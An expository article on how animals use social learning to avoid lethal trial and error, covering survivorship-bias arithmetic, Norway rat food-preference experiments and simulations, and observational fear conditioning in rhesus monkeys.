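# Social learning as a substitute for dangerous individual exploration

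## Why some options cannot be learned about by trying them

Social learning is learning from what other individuals do, what happens to them, or traces they leave behind, such as the smell of food on their breath. The individual that supplies the information is called the demonstrator, whether or not it means to teach, and the one that learns is called the observer. Biologists have observed social learning in insects, fish, birds, reptiles and mammals, and humans depend on it more than any other species does. In individual learning, by contrast, an animal learns about an option by trying it and experiencing the result.

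Individual learning requires exploration, which means choosing an option of unknown value over the best known one. Garg, Deng and Mobbs (2026), in *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups*, treat the balance between exploring and choosing the best known option as one of the basic trade-offs in foraging. An animal that explores too little may miss a better food, and one that explores too much wastes time on bad ones, but it can usually make up these losses later. Some options, however, can kill the chooser, such as a poisonous berry or a water hole with a crocodile in it. Trial and error works badly for these lethal options because an animal that dies of its mistake learns nothing from it.

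### Why trial and error needs survivable errors

A simple learning rule makes the difficulty concrete. Psychologists call it the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, gave it to simulated animals that chose repeatedly among ten options. The learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option is worth. After choosing an option and receiving a reward R, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it received:

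new Q = old Q + α × (R − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Lindström and colleagues set it at 0.3, drew the rewards from the range 0 to 20, and started every estimate at 10. If a food has a reward of 0, the animal's estimate falls from 10 to 7 after one meal and to 4.9 after two, and the animal chooses other foods more often. Each error wastes a meal and makes the animal less likely to repeat it.

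Now suppose the food yields a reward of 20 but kills half of the animals that eat it. The survivors raise their estimates from 10 to 13, and to 15.1 if they survive a second meal. The dead can't update theirs, so the only animals that learn about the food learn that it is good. In the simulation, a lone learner could acquire a negative value for a deadly option only through an inborn bias against it.

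Many real poisons taste bitter or cause nausea at a dose well below a fatal one, so a cautious animal can survive some of them by nibbling and waiting. This works only when the harm grows with the dose and appears early enough for the animal to stop, so it does not work for dangers such as crocodiles. Researchers who study artificial learning agents use the broader term "trap" for any state from which an agent can never recover its earlier prospects.

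### Ten foods, three of them deadly

Suppose an animal faces ten unfamiliar foods. Seven are safe, and each of the other three kills half of those who eat it. The animal has to eat, but it cannot tell which foods are dangerous. (This is the set-up of Lindström and colleagues, who varied the number of dangerous options from none to seven.) If the animal tries every food once, it survives with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If it tries only five foods, chosen at random, it still survives only about 41% of the time.

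The one animal in eight that survives eating all ten foods still does not know which three to avoid, unless the deadly foods also make their survivors ill. The chance of surviving all ten foods twice is one in 64.

A living demonstrator changes the position a good deal. Before it sees anything, the observer should give any particular food a 0.3 chance of being lethal. It then watches another animal eat that food and live. A safe food always produces this result and a lethal one produces it half the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the food is lethal becomes

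(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.18.

Each further meal that ends well halves the odds again.

| Meals watched, all survived | Chance that the food is lethal | Chance that the observer's own first meal kills it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

If the observer ate the food itself and survived, the chance that the food is poisonous would also fall from 0.3 to 0.18, but eating carries a 15% risk of death and watching carries none. These figures assume that the outcome of each meal is independent of the others. If some individuals tolerate the poison, five meals by one animal provide less evidence than one meal by each of five animals.

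A death is far more informative than a survival. Safe foods in this example never kill, so one death from a food proves it lethal. Animals also die for other reasons, which weakens the evidence. If 5% of them died by chance soon after any meal, a single death would put the food's chance of being lethal at about 0.82.

Social learning still requires someone to try each food first. Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001), in *Explaining social learning of food preferences without aversions*, describe social species as spreading the risks of exploration over many individuals. In the example, a group of 100 could test each food on up to five members, one at a time, while everyone watched, and drop the food at the first death. It would lose about one member for each lethal food, or about three in all, whereas about 88 would die if all 100 tried every food. But each member does best by letting the others go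 first. Garg and colleagues describe the same tension in the search for food, where some foragers find it and others live off the finds. When too many wait, the group makes few discoveries.

### When the observer meets only survivors

The table holds for an observer that picks out particular animals before they eat and tracks them afterwards. Animals rarely observe others this way. More often, they encounter others that have already eaten, and they see only the survivors.

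Suppose the observer finds five living animals that have each eaten a certain food once. If only five animals ate it, they all survived, and the chance that the food is lethal is 0.013, as before. If ten ate it, five died and the food is certainly lethal. The observer sees the same five animals in both cases. If it initially thought that five eaters and ten were equally likely, it should now put the chance that the food is lethal at about 0.11, because a lethal food leaves exactly five of ten eaters alive about a quarter of the time. This is eight times the figure for an observer that watched everything.

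An observer with even less idea of how many tried the food may learn nothing from the survivors. If it considers every order of magnitude equally likely for the number of eaters, the five survivors leave the chance at 0.3, where it began, and fifty would too, because a lethal food eaten by a large crowd explains them as well as a safe food eaten by a small one.

Seeing an animal survive eating a food can still be good evidence that the food is safe in two cases. First, the observer may know something about how many animals tried it. If its companions hardly ever try new foods, for instance, only a few can have tasted this one. Second, the observer may see a long habit instead of a single meal. If a food killed half its eaters at each meal, about a billion animals would have had to start eating it for one to survive thirty meals. An established diet is therefore much better evidence than a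 recent experiment, even if the observer doesn't know how many others tried the food.

Evidence of harm also becomes scarcer as an option becomes deadlier, because fewer sick survivors are left to learn from. In a simulation of foraging rats by Noble and colleagues, about 13 of every 1,000 rats returning to the nest showed signs of sickness when toxins never killed. The figure fell to 3.3 when toxins killed 40% of the time, and to zero when they always killed, since no poisoned rat survived to return. Caution probably contributed to the decline too, as rats in the harsher runs ate fewer new foods. In a model by Lindström and colleagues, parents could pass their estimates on to their offspring, but every parent had survived its own choices, so it had nothing to pass on about which options kill unless it had also watched others die.

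### Habits, harm and warnings

An observer can get three kinds of information from others, which differ in what they reveal and in who bears the risk of obtaining them.

The habits of survivors are the easiest to observe. The foods they eat are probably not deadly, so an observer can stay safe by eating only those. Noble and colleagues call this an indirect way of learning what not to eat. Norway rats rely on it, even acquiring a taste for what a poisoned companion has eaten. This method does not show which foods are deadly, and it may leave out safe ones. If seven foods are safe and a demonstrator eats only four of them, an observer that copies it misses the other three.

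An observer that sees another animal harmed can learn directly what to avoid, which it cannot do from the habits of survivors. Noble and colleagues cite experiments in which red-winged blackbirds came to avoid an unpalatable food after seeing another bird react to it once, and in which day-old chicks showed a similar ability. One sighting can outweigh a great deal of good experience. Lindström and colleagues scored an observed death as a reward of −1,000, which lowers an estimate from 10 to −293 in one step, while the best possible meal raises it only to 13. But this kind of learning requires a victim and an onlooker who is present when the harm appears and can connect it with its cause, so other animals may not learn to avoid a poison that takes effect overnight in a burrow.

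A warning or veto, such as an alarm call or a parent taking a berry away, comes before the act, so no one has to get hurt on that occasion, although someone must have learned of the danger earlier or inherited a fear of it. In the ten-food example, a warner who knows the three deadly foods raises the animal's chance of survival from 12.5% to 100% and leaves it seven foods to eat. An overcautious warner who forbids five foods, including the three deadly ones, keeps the animal just as safe but deprives it of two good foods. If the warner knows only two of the three, an animal that assumes the other eight foods are safe and eats them all survives half the time. A mistaken warning is also hard to correct, because those who obey it never try the food and so never find out that it was safe.

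### When copying pays

The standard account of when animals should learn from others is the costly information hypothesis, which the cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have developed since 1985. It holds that animals should rely more on social learning when learning alone takes more time or energy, or is more dangerous. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) summarise their earlier models as showing that natural selection favours keeping socially learned behaviour unmodified when individual learning is "costly or error prone" and the environment varies, but not too much.

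In the same paper they derive a condition for a simple case, in which a useful skill can be learned either alone or from others:

(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) × (1 − γ) × [D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K

Here, δ is the chance that an individual acquires the skill alone, n is the number of others a social learner observes, and γ is the chance that the environment changes between generations and makes the old skill useless. D is the benefit of having the skill, C_I and C_S are the costs of learning it individually and socially, and K is the fixed cost of having the capacity for social learning. When the condition holds, social learners do better than individual learners whatever the mix of the two in the population.

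In an invented example, δ is 0.5, there are five others to observe, γ is 0.1, D is 1, and the penalty for individual learning is 0.1 greater than for social learning. The left-hand side is then about 0.52, so the capacity is worth having as long as K is below that. If the difference in penalties is 1 instead of 0.1, the left-hand side rises to about 1.31, as the costly information hypothesis would predict.

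But if the cost difference returns to 0.1 and the skill becomes so hard that only one individual in a hundred acquires it alone, the left-hand side drops to about 0.05. The observer then badly needs help but finds almost nobody worth watching. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, reached a similar result by simulating foragers that had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Foragers that could perceive only a few of a mushroom's features had the most to gain from advice, but their companions had the same limitation and advised them badly. Social learning gave its largest advantage at moderate levels of ability.

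Both models assume less danger than the ten-food example. A poisonous mushroom in Taylor-Davies's simulation takes one point from a starting store of five, so a forager can make several mistakes and learn from each. Boyd and Richerson's condition counts danger as a loss to the learner and has no separate term for learners who die before anyone can observe them. When an option is lethal, the danger that makes copying attractive also removes the demonstrators whose experience would have identified it as deadly.

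## How rats learn what to eat from other rats

Norway rats, the brown rats common on farms and in cities, eat a wide range of foods. They live in colonies around a shared burrow and return to it between foraging trips. Research on how they choose food goes back partly to attempts to poison them. In 1950 Fritz Steiniger, an applied ecologist trying to make rat control more efficient, reported that a poisoned bait lost its effect if people used it in one area for a long time. *The Social Transmission of Food Preferences in Small Colonies of Norway Rats* (Allen, 1994) recounts his main observation that the offspring of rats that had survived the poison rejected the bait without any previous contact with it. Steiniger thought that the adults put their young off the bait by marking it with urine.

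His evidence was anecdotal, and a young rat could refuse a bait either because it has learned that the bait is bad or because it has learned that some other food is good and is wary of everything else. The difference matters if the bait becomes familiar, because a rat that is only wary of strange food will then start to eat it. Laboratory experiments since 1971 mostly support the second explanation.

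### Following adults to food

Galef and Clark (1971), in *Social factors in the poison avoidance and feeding behavior of wild and domesticated rat pups*, recreated Steiniger's situation in ten experiments with wild rats, the laboratory-born offspring of wild rats, and a domestic strain. They gave a colony of adult wild rats two palatable foods, one of which had earlier made the adults ill. Researchers in this field usually use lithium chloride as the poison because it can make a rat ill without killing it. The adults avoided the food they associated with the poison, and when they had pups, the pups ate none of it either. The pups continued to avoid it after the experimenters moved them to a new enclosure without adults.

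Galef and Clark explained this in three stages. The pups first follow the adults to food, then learn the taste and smell of what they eat there, and finally avoid other foods because of neophobia, an inborn wariness of anything unfamiliar. The pups never learn that the other food is bad. Galef and Clark therefore regarded the behaviour mainly as a way for newly weaned rats to find food, with protection from poison as a side effect.

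In the first stage, rat pups tend to approach places where adults are and begin to feed there, without imitating the adults. Galef (1971) found this in three experiments with 33 mothers and their young, reported in *Social effects in the weaning of domestic rat pups*.

Another possible explanation was that adults carried crumbs of their food into the nest on their fur and whiskers, and the pups got used to the taste there and looked for it outside. Clark and Galef (1972), in *The effects of forced nest-site feeding on the food preferences of wild rat pups*, tested this with colonies of one male and five female wild rats. For three hours a day, each colony had a bowl of ordinary powdered rat chow and a bowl of mainly sugar and milk protein, which rats normally much prefer. This time the researchers taught the adults to avoid the sweeter food with an electric shock from the bowl instead of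 poison. They switched the shock off when the pups were 14 days old and had not yet begun to eat solid food.

From the age of 16 days, each litter also spent three hours a day shut in its nest box with a cup of food. Two litters had chow in the cup, and two had the sweeter food that the adults were avoiding. When they came out, all four litters began by eating chow with the adults, which is evidence against the idea that pups look for whatever they have tasted in the nest. The litters that had known only chow in the nest ate nothing else outside it for 16 days. The other two eventually tried the sweeter food, one after 208 recorded feedings on chow and the other after 889.

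Familiarity with the avoided food therefore seems to have been enough to end the avoidance, as expected if the pups had avoided it only because it was unfamiliar. The experiment was small, with two litters in each condition, but its result fits the three-stage explanation well. It also shows that following adults protects a pup from a poisonous food only while that food remains unfamiliar. Harmless contact with the food's taste or smell may end the pup's wariness.

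Adults also influence their young before weaning. A mother's milk can carry the flavour of her diet, and her pups may later prefer foods with that flavour. Galef and Clark (1972), in *Mother's milk and adult presence*, identified cues from nursing as one of two ways adults affect a pup's first choice of solid food.

Steiniger was half right about urine. Rats do mark feeding sites, but the marks attract other rats. Laland and Plotkin (1993), in *Social transmission of food preferences among Norway rats by marking of food sites*, kept four rats for 48 hours in a V-shaped enclosure with one bowl of food in one arm, flavoured with either cinnamon or cocoa. The rats left about 39 urine marks in the half with the bowl and 12 in the other half. They also left more droppings near the bowl. Laland and Plotkin then removed the rats, put a bowl of the other flavour in the other arm, and brought in a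 new rat for 24 hours, either at once or three days later.

| What the new rat found | Cinnamon food eaten (g) | Cocoa food eaten (g) |
|---|---|---|
| A clean enclosure | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Fresh marks around the cinnamon food | 19.2 | 1.0 |
| Fresh marks around the cocoa food | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Three-day-old marks around the cinnamon food | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Three-day-old marks around the cocoa food | 13.3 | 2.4 |

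Rats in a clean enclosure much preferred the cinnamon food to the cocoa food, but fresh marks around the cocoa food reversed this preference. After three days the marks no longer had a measurable effect. The rats that left the marks had eaten harmless food, so the experiment does not rule out that rats mark a bait differently after it has made them ill. But a simpler explanation for Steiniger's observation is that the adults had left marks around other foods, which drew the young rats there.

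### The smell of food on another rat's breath

A rat can also learn about a food from a companion that ate it somewhere else. Bennett Galef, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, studied this for many years with his students and co-workers, and Galef (1995), in *Norway Rats' Communication About Foods and Feeding Sites*, reviews the results. The basic procedure imitates a forager that comes back to its burrow and meets another rat there:

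1. Two rats live together for two days with ordinary chow, so that they get used to each other and to the cage.
2. The experimenter moves one of them, the demonstrator, behind a screen and gives it no food for 24 hours, so that it will eat when it gets the chance.
3. The demonstrator spends 30 minutes in another room, where it eats a food flavoured with either cocoa or cinnamon.
4. The demonstrator returns, and the two rats interact freely for 15 minutes.
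5. The experimenter takes the demonstrator away and gives the observer a weighed cup of each food for 22 hours.

Observers whose demonstrators had eaten cocoa ate a larger share of cocoa than those whose demonstrators had eaten cinnamon. The observers had not seen their demonstrators eat and had no contact with the feeding place.

Observers had to smell the demonstrator's food to develop a preference for it. Galef and a colleague rinsed some observers' noses with zinc sulphate, which temporarily removes a rat's sense of smell, and these rats showed no preference for the demonstrator's food. Observers whose noses were rinsed with salt water chose it as usual. Human volunteers could also smell the food on the breath of recently fed rats, and identified which of the two flavours a rat had eaten with 85 to 90% accuracy.

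Rats avoid unfamiliar foods, but familiarity alone does not seem to explain why they prefer a food they have smelled on another rat. Galef gave rats one of two foods for half an hour a day on five days, and a choice between both for the rest of each day. The extra half-hour had no effect on what they chose. The same rats then spent half an hour a day with a demonstrator that had eaten one of the foods, and their choices shifted strongly towards that food. By then they had been living on both flavours for a week, so both were already familiar.

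Something about the other rat must therefore matter as well as the smell of the food. To find out what, Galef and a colleague put an observer in a cardboard bucket with one end of a demonstrator sticking into it, and varied the demonstrator. An anaesthetised rat with food powder on its face had a strong effect on the observer's preference. A freshly killed rat with food on its face had significantly less influence, and so did an anaesthetised rat with the powder on its rear end. A rat-sized roll of gauze stuffed with cotton and dusted with food produced no preference. Only the front end of a live rat breathes, so the researchers looked for an active substance in the breath.

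Galef, Mason and colleagues (1988), in *Carbon disulfide*, found two sulphur compounds on rat breath, carbonyl sulfide and carbon disulfide. They worked with carbon disulfide partly because it is a liquid at room temperature and so easier to handle than carbonyl sulfide, a gas. A few drops of a dilute solution (10 parts per million in water) made the food-dusted cotton roll as effective as an anaesthetised rat. Plain water had no such effect.

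Carbon disulfide can also make real bait more attractive. In field tests that Galef describes, over six nights, three wild colonies on farms ate at least three times as much from bait stations with a vial of carbon disulfide solution as from stations without one. He mentions practical problems with using it for large-scale rat control.

Carbon disulfide combined with a food smell is good evidence that a living rat has eaten the food, though like all evidence from survivors, it leaves out the rats that died. But an anaesthetised rat's breath was enough to produce a preference, so the signal evidently does not depend on the demonstrator being well.

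### How long the preferences last

Galef found that a preference learned this way could last. Observers spent half an hour a day for five days with a demonstrator that had eaten either cinnamon or cocoa food, and could choose between the two foods the rest of the time. The two groups' preferences still differed at least two weeks later. In a similar 25-day experiment with food containing cayenne pepper, which rats normally dislike, some observers appeared to develop a liking for it. Rats that had eaten the peppery food alone for the same short periods did not.

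Contact with a companion that has eaten a food can even reverse a rat's learned aversion to it. Galef fed rats a palatable food and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes illness and normally produces a strong aversion to the last food eaten. A day later, some of these rats spent time with demonstrators that had just eaten the same food. When he then offered them that food and an unfamiliar one, they behaved as if they had never been ill. Injected rats that had encountered only a bowl of the food continued to avoid it. Losing the aversion was appropriate in this experiment because the injection, not the food, had caused the illness. In the wild, a rat could lose its aversion to a food that really was poisonous in the same way.

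The effect can also outlast the rats that started it. Allen made groups of four domestic rats ill after they had eaten one of two pungent foods, flavoured with cayenne pepper or with wasabi. He put each group in an enclosure with both foods and replaced one rat a day with a newcomer that had tried neither. After four days none of the original rats remained, but the newcomers still preferred the food the originals had chosen, and continued to do so for the four days Allen kept measuring. In a second experiment he filmed the newcomers at the food bowls. The last to arrive had never met any of the poisoned rats, yet it did not spend significantly longer at the avoided bowl than the first, which had lived with three of them.

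Allen's newcomers still ate some of the food, and he noted that his results therefore did not confirm Steiniger's account. An occasional meal from the wrong bowl did no harm in his enclosures. If each such meal had carried a 50% risk of death, a rat with a one-in-ten chance of eating from that bowl at each meal would have had only about a 60% chance of surviving ten meals. Galef and Clark's wild pups ate none of the food the adults avoided, perhaps partly because wild rats are especially wary of unfamiliar foods.

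Preferences based on marks at a feeding site are less stable than those based on breath. Laland and Plotkin put eight rats in the same enclosure one after another, each for a day, so that each could respond to the marks of earlier rats and add its own. A preference for cinnamon lasted through all eight rats, but rats in clean enclosures preferred cinnamon anyway. A preference for cocoa, which rats liked less, disappeared within three days. The preferences were more stable when the rats could also smell food on a demonstrator's breath.

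In most of these experiments the observer chose its food alone, whereas wild rats forage in groups. Damphousse, Marrone and Miller (2019) studied the effect of this difference in *Pair foraging degrades socially transmitted food preferences in rats*. They gave 63 male rats a preference for cinnamon or cocoa by letting each spend 30 minutes with a demonstrator. Then 43 of them foraged in pairs in an open arena containing both foods, for 30 minutes a day on five days. The others, a control group that ended with 18 rats, had the same foods for the same time, but alone in their home cages.

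After the five days, the rats that had foraged in pairs had lost their preference, while the solitary rats had kept theirs. The loss appeared after only one or two sessions. It made no difference whether a rat's partner shared its preference, so the rats were not simply picking up the opposite preference from each other. Bolder rats, which explored more in separate tests, lost more of their preference than shy ones. Partners affected when rats ate, since shy rats often ate at the same time as a bolder partner, but apparently had little effect on which food the rats chose.

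There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Damphousse and colleagues could not separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of searching for food in a large, unfamiliar arena, because the paired rats differed from the solitary ones in both ways. And when they renewed the same rats' preferences and repeated the experiment, the contrast between the groups was much weaker. On the study's statistical measure, the solitary rats' preferences shifted almost as much as those of the paired rats, though the solitary rats' shift was not statistically significant in so small a group. The two groups also did not differ significantly after foraging. The experiment still shows that a preference that lasts for weeks in a cage may fade quickly when rats forage under more natural conditions.

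Recent work on mice also found a short-lived effect. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Oxytocin receptor signaling in the dorsal lateral septum*, let observers spend 15 minutes with a demonstrator that had eaten a flavour mice normally like less. Immediately afterwards, the observers preferred that flavour. A day later, the males no longer showed a significant preference, and the females' preference was significantly weaker. Galef's longest-lasting effects followed five meetings with a demonstrator. The repeated meetings and the use of rats rather than mice may each partly explain why those effects lasted longer.

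The same study suggests that companions affect which food a mouse chooses but not how much it eats. When Fu and colleagues silenced neurons in the lateral septum, a brain region closely linked to the hippocampus, the mice went back to the flavour they would have preferred without a demonstrator, but the total amount they ate did not change significantly.

### Learning from a sick companion

Rats can become more willing to eat a food after meeting a visibly sick companion that has eaten it, even though the companion's illness is a good reason to avoid the food. Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin (1990), in *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions to toxic baits*, ran three experiments to test whether rats avoid a food they smell on a sick companion's breath, using demonstrators made ill by lithium chloride injections. In one test, observers that had already learned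 to avoid an unfamiliar food met a sick demonstrator that had eaten the same food, and their aversion was substantially weaker afterwards.

Galef reports that rats with no earlier experience of the food make the same mistake. In repeated experiments, in his laboratory and elsewhere, they came to prefer foods that sick demonstrators had eaten. He concludes that this form of social learning evolved to help rats find safe and nutritious food, and that it does not help them identify poisons. Finding enough to eat may be as serious a problem for a rat as avoiding poison, although researchers had paid far more attention to poison in the decades before his review.

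Rats can detect illness in a companion. Noble and colleagues describe experiments on the "poisoned partner" effect, in which a rat drank a flavoured liquid while sharing a cage with a poisoned rat. It later avoided the liquid, much as if it had been ill itself. This observer had tasted the liquid, whereas observers in Galef's experiments only smelled the food on the demonstrator. Rats can also tell what a companion has eaten, but they do not seem to combine this with signs that the companion is ill.

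The two effects could mislead a rat if they occurred together. A rat that had just drunk something harmless and then met a poisoned companion might learn to avoid that drink and prefer the food that had poisoned the companion. Whether this happens in real burrows would depend on how often rats meet sick companions and how soon after a meal.

The blackbirds and chicks of the previous section do better than rats, since they learn to avoid a food by watching another bird react badly to it. Part of the reason may be that a bird sees the food and the reaction together, while a rat in a burrow meets its companion after the meal, perhaps before any illness has appeared, and has only a smell to connect the illness with a food. But timing alone does not explain the difference, because in the laboratory a rat comes to prefer a food even when it smells that food on a demonstrator that is already sick.

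### Why rats may gain little from noticing illness

Noble and colleagues looked for an evolutionary explanation using the simulation of foraging rats mentioned in the previous section. They designed it to show when natural selection would favour attention to a companion's health. Up to 500 simulated rats lived in 25 nests and foraged at 50 sites. There were always ten types of food, and every 16 days a new type replaced an old one. On average, one type in ten was toxic. A rat that ate a toxic food died with a fixed probability, called the lethality level. If it survived, it became ill, learned to avoid the food, and returned to the nest, where it showed signs of sickness during the next round of meetings.

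Each rat inherited four genes from its single parent, with a small chance of mutation:

- Gene E set how likely the rat was to eat an unfamiliar food.
- Gene S determined whether it smelled the breath of other rats in the nest.
- Gene P set the proportion of nest-mates that it tried to smell.
- Gene D determined whether it distinguished sick nest-mates from healthy ones. A rat with this gene learned to avoid an unfamiliar food that it smelled on a sick rat. A rat without it came to prefer any unfamiliar food that it smelled, whatever the other rat's health.

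Smelling and distinguishing each used 0.2 units of energy a day, compared with 1 unit a day for staying alive. A rat with gene D misjudged the health of a nest-mate 5% of the time. Rats that ate well could reproduce, so useful combinations of genes spread. Noble and colleagues ran the simulation ten times at each of 21 lethality levels, from toxins that never killed to toxins that always did. Each run lasted 25,000 simulated days, or more than 80 generations.

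| Chance that a toxic meal kills | Eating unfamiliar food | Smelling nest-mates | Distinguishing sick from healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.3 | Almost always | Rare | Rare |
| About 0.4 | Much less often | Nearly all rats | Nearly all rats |
| Above about 0.55 | Very rarely | Nearly all rats | Largely absent |

When toxins seldom killed, the rats did best by trying foods for themselves. The change to copying came abruptly, between lethality levels of 0.3 and 0.35. Just before it, poisoning caused about 80% of all deaths. By then, individual learning was so dangerous that rats did better by relying on their nest-mates.

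At a lethality level of about 0.4, the simulated rats learned both preferences and aversions from others, as blackbirds and chicks may do. Above about 0.55, they still copied other rats but ignored whether those rats were sick, as real Norway rats do. Rats that distinguished sick from healthy nest-mates smelled about 11 a day, but at higher lethality levels this number fell to as few as two before rising again in the deadliest environments. Each extra nest-mate a rat smells is another chance to acquire a preference for poison if the rat cannot recognise illness, but this matters less when hardly any poisoned rats survive to return.

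In the model, rats stopped paying attention to illness as poisons became more lethal, mainly because of the shortage of sick survivors described in the previous section. At a lethality level of 0.4, there were 3.3 sick rats per 1,000, so a rat that smelled two nest-mates a day would meet a sick one about once in 150 days. At higher levels it would meet one even less often, but gene D would still use extra energy every day.

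Noble and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning the simulation and adding sick rats to the nests whenever their number fell below 3.3 per 1,000. Gene D then remained common even when toxins always killed. Only the supply of sick rats had changed, so a shortage of them must have been a large part of why the gene disappeared in the original runs.

Mistakes about health also mattered. With an error rate of 5%, a rat that met 1,000 nest-mates, 3.3 of them sick, would correctly recognise about three sick ones and wrongly judge about 50 healthy ones to be sick. Only about one in 17 of the nest-mates it judged sick would actually be sick. Each time it misjudged a healthy nest-mate, it could reject a good food that was new to it. Gene D still spread with this error rate when the lethality level was 0.4, presumably because preferring a poison does so much more harm than losing one good food.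 In another version of the simulation, rats never wrongly rejected a good food, and gene D survived over a somewhat wider range of lethality levels. This change had a smaller effect than keeping sick rats in the nests.

The model's values for energy use and error rates are guesses, because nobody has measured them in real rats, and they affect the result. Between lethality levels of 0.6 and 0.8, gene D disappeared only if smelling and distinguishing both used energy and the rats made errors both in judging health and in remembering foods. Noble and colleagues started each run with cautious rats that already smelled their nest-mates and knew which of the first ten foods were safe, because populations with random behaviour often died out where toxins were very lethal. The simulation can therefore show how selection maintains copying in a dangerous environment, but not how copying could have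 started there.

It is also compatible with Galef's explanation that the system evolved for finding food, since a rat that seldom meets a sick companion may still learn about good foods from healthy ones every day. Noble and colleagues predict that if blackbirds and chicks evolved with less lethal toxins, they should have more learned aversions than Norway rats and pay attention to a larger share of their companions. Confirming this could support their explanation. The assumption about toxins would be harder to check, because that would require estimating how deadly toxic foods were for each species' ancestors.

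The most serious difficulty is how quickly poisons work. In the basic model, a fatally poisoned rat died at once, before it could return to the nest. Galef pointed out that wild rats can fall ill after a delay and remain ill for some time, so the researchers tried several other versions. When dying rats could return and show signs of sickness, selection favoured gene D even at high lethality levels, and the model no longer matched real rats. When illness was delayed but fatally poisoned rats died as soon as it began, selection worked against the gene even more strongly than in the basic model. Some poisoned rats still looked healthy when their nest-mates smelled them, so judging a food by the health of the rat that had eaten it led to more mistakes.

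The explanation therefore depends on natural toxins killing rats before they can return to the burrow and be visibly ill there. Rat poison manufacturers rely on slow-acting products, which give a poisoned rat time to go home and pass on a preference for the bait. When Noble and colleagues published their model, nobody knew whether natural toxins usually kill slowly too.

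## How monkeys and birds learn what to fear from others

Rats seem to learn little from a companion's illness, but many animals learn to fear something after seeing another individual react to it with fear or pain. Psychologists call this observational conditioning. It is especially useful against predators, which, like poisons, are unsafe to learn about by trial and error. An inborn fear of every possible predator would avoid that risk, but Ohman and Mineka (2001) argue in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* that it could not keep up with new predators. Such a fear would also keep animals away from good feeding places where the only predators hunt other species. An animal that learns from its companions' fear can adjust to local dangers without first surviving an attack.

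### Snake fear in rhesus monkeys

The best-known experiments are on rhesus monkeys. In 1980 the psychologist Susan Mineka and two colleagues compared ten monkeys raised in the wild with ten raised in a laboratory. They put food on the far side of a snake and recorded how willing each monkey was to approach the food and how disturbed it seemed. According to the abstract in *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in PsychTable's online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, most wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

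Rhesus monkeys do not seem to be born with a strong fear of snakes. Wild ones could have acquired their fear either from dangerous encounters of their own or from watching other monkeys. In 1984 Mineka and her colleagues tested whether watching was enough. In *Mineka et al. (1984) Critique*, a student's summary of the experiment, Vaninetti (2023) describes five wild-reared demonstrators and six observers, with six sessions of 15 trials each. Vaninetti reports that all six observers acquired a fear of snakes and still had it three months later.

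Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, give a slightly weaker result, writing that "most" of the observers in this experiment and a similar one from 1985 became afraid. Cook and Mineka worked on both experiments, so their version is probably right. The 1985 observers were unrelated to their demonstrators, so the learning does not depend on kinship. Cook and Mineka also confirm that the fear lasted three months and say they found this repeatedly.

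To measure fear, the researchers put the monkey in a cage facing an open, transparent box with an object inside and a treat on a ledge at the back. A calm monkey reached over the object and took the treat within seconds, while a frightened one hesitated or left the food alone. The researchers timed the delay, up to 60 seconds. They also looked for 12 signs of distress, such as retreating to the back of the cage, clutching its sides, grimacing and raising the fur.

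### What the observer has to see

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral signal predicts something that already provokes a reaction, as when a dog learns that a bell predicts food. In these experiments, the snake was the signal, and it predicted the demonstrator's fear, which monkeys already find disturbing to see. Mineka and Cook tested this account in three experiments published in 1993.

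The first experiment showed that the more fear the demonstrators displayed, the more fear the observers displayed while watching them. In the second experiment, some observers could see the snake that had frightened the demonstrator and others could not. All were distressed during the first session, but only those that could see the snake continued to react in later sessions. The others apparently got used to the demonstrator's behaviour. In the third experiment, a single session was enough to give observers a significant fear of snakes, so the observers in the second experiment that could see the snake were probably reacting to the snake itself by their second session.

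Griffin (2004), in *Social learning about predators*, found a similar pattern in other groups of animals. Observers show little or no response to a stimulus before training, but avoid it after it has appeared with an alarmed demonstrator. Their alarm during training also tends to match the demonstrator's, so they may also learn something about how dangerous the stimulus is.

If other species resemble the monkeys in the second experiment, they will soon stop responding to alarms with no visible cause. This would keep an animal from wasting much time reacting to a nervous companion. But an observer that never sees the predator will not learn what to avoid, however often its companions panic.

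### Snakes and crocodiles, flowers and rabbits

Mineka and Cook also wanted to know whether a monkey would learn to fear anything that seemed to frighten another monkey. They couldn't test this with live demonstrators, because a monkey that is terrified of snakes will not act terrified of flowers, and a weaker display of fear would produce less fear in the observer. So they filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, and edited the tapes to replace the snake with another object. Different groups of observers saw the same fearful behaviour, apparently directed at different objects.

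The 1989 paper reports two experiments with such tapes, one with 22 laboratory-reared observers and one with 20. Each observer watched two tapes per session for 12 sessions over three to four weeks. The tapes also showed the demonstrators calmly reaching over wooden blocks that were already familiar to the observers.

| Demonstrator seemed afraid of | Demonstrator seemed calm with | What observers came to fear |
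|---|---|---|
| Toy snakes | Wooden blocks | Toy snakes |
| Artificial flowers | Wooden blocks | Nothing |
| Toy crocodile | Toy rabbit, wooden blocks | Toy crocodile |
| Toy rabbit | Toy crocodile, wooden blocks | Nothing |

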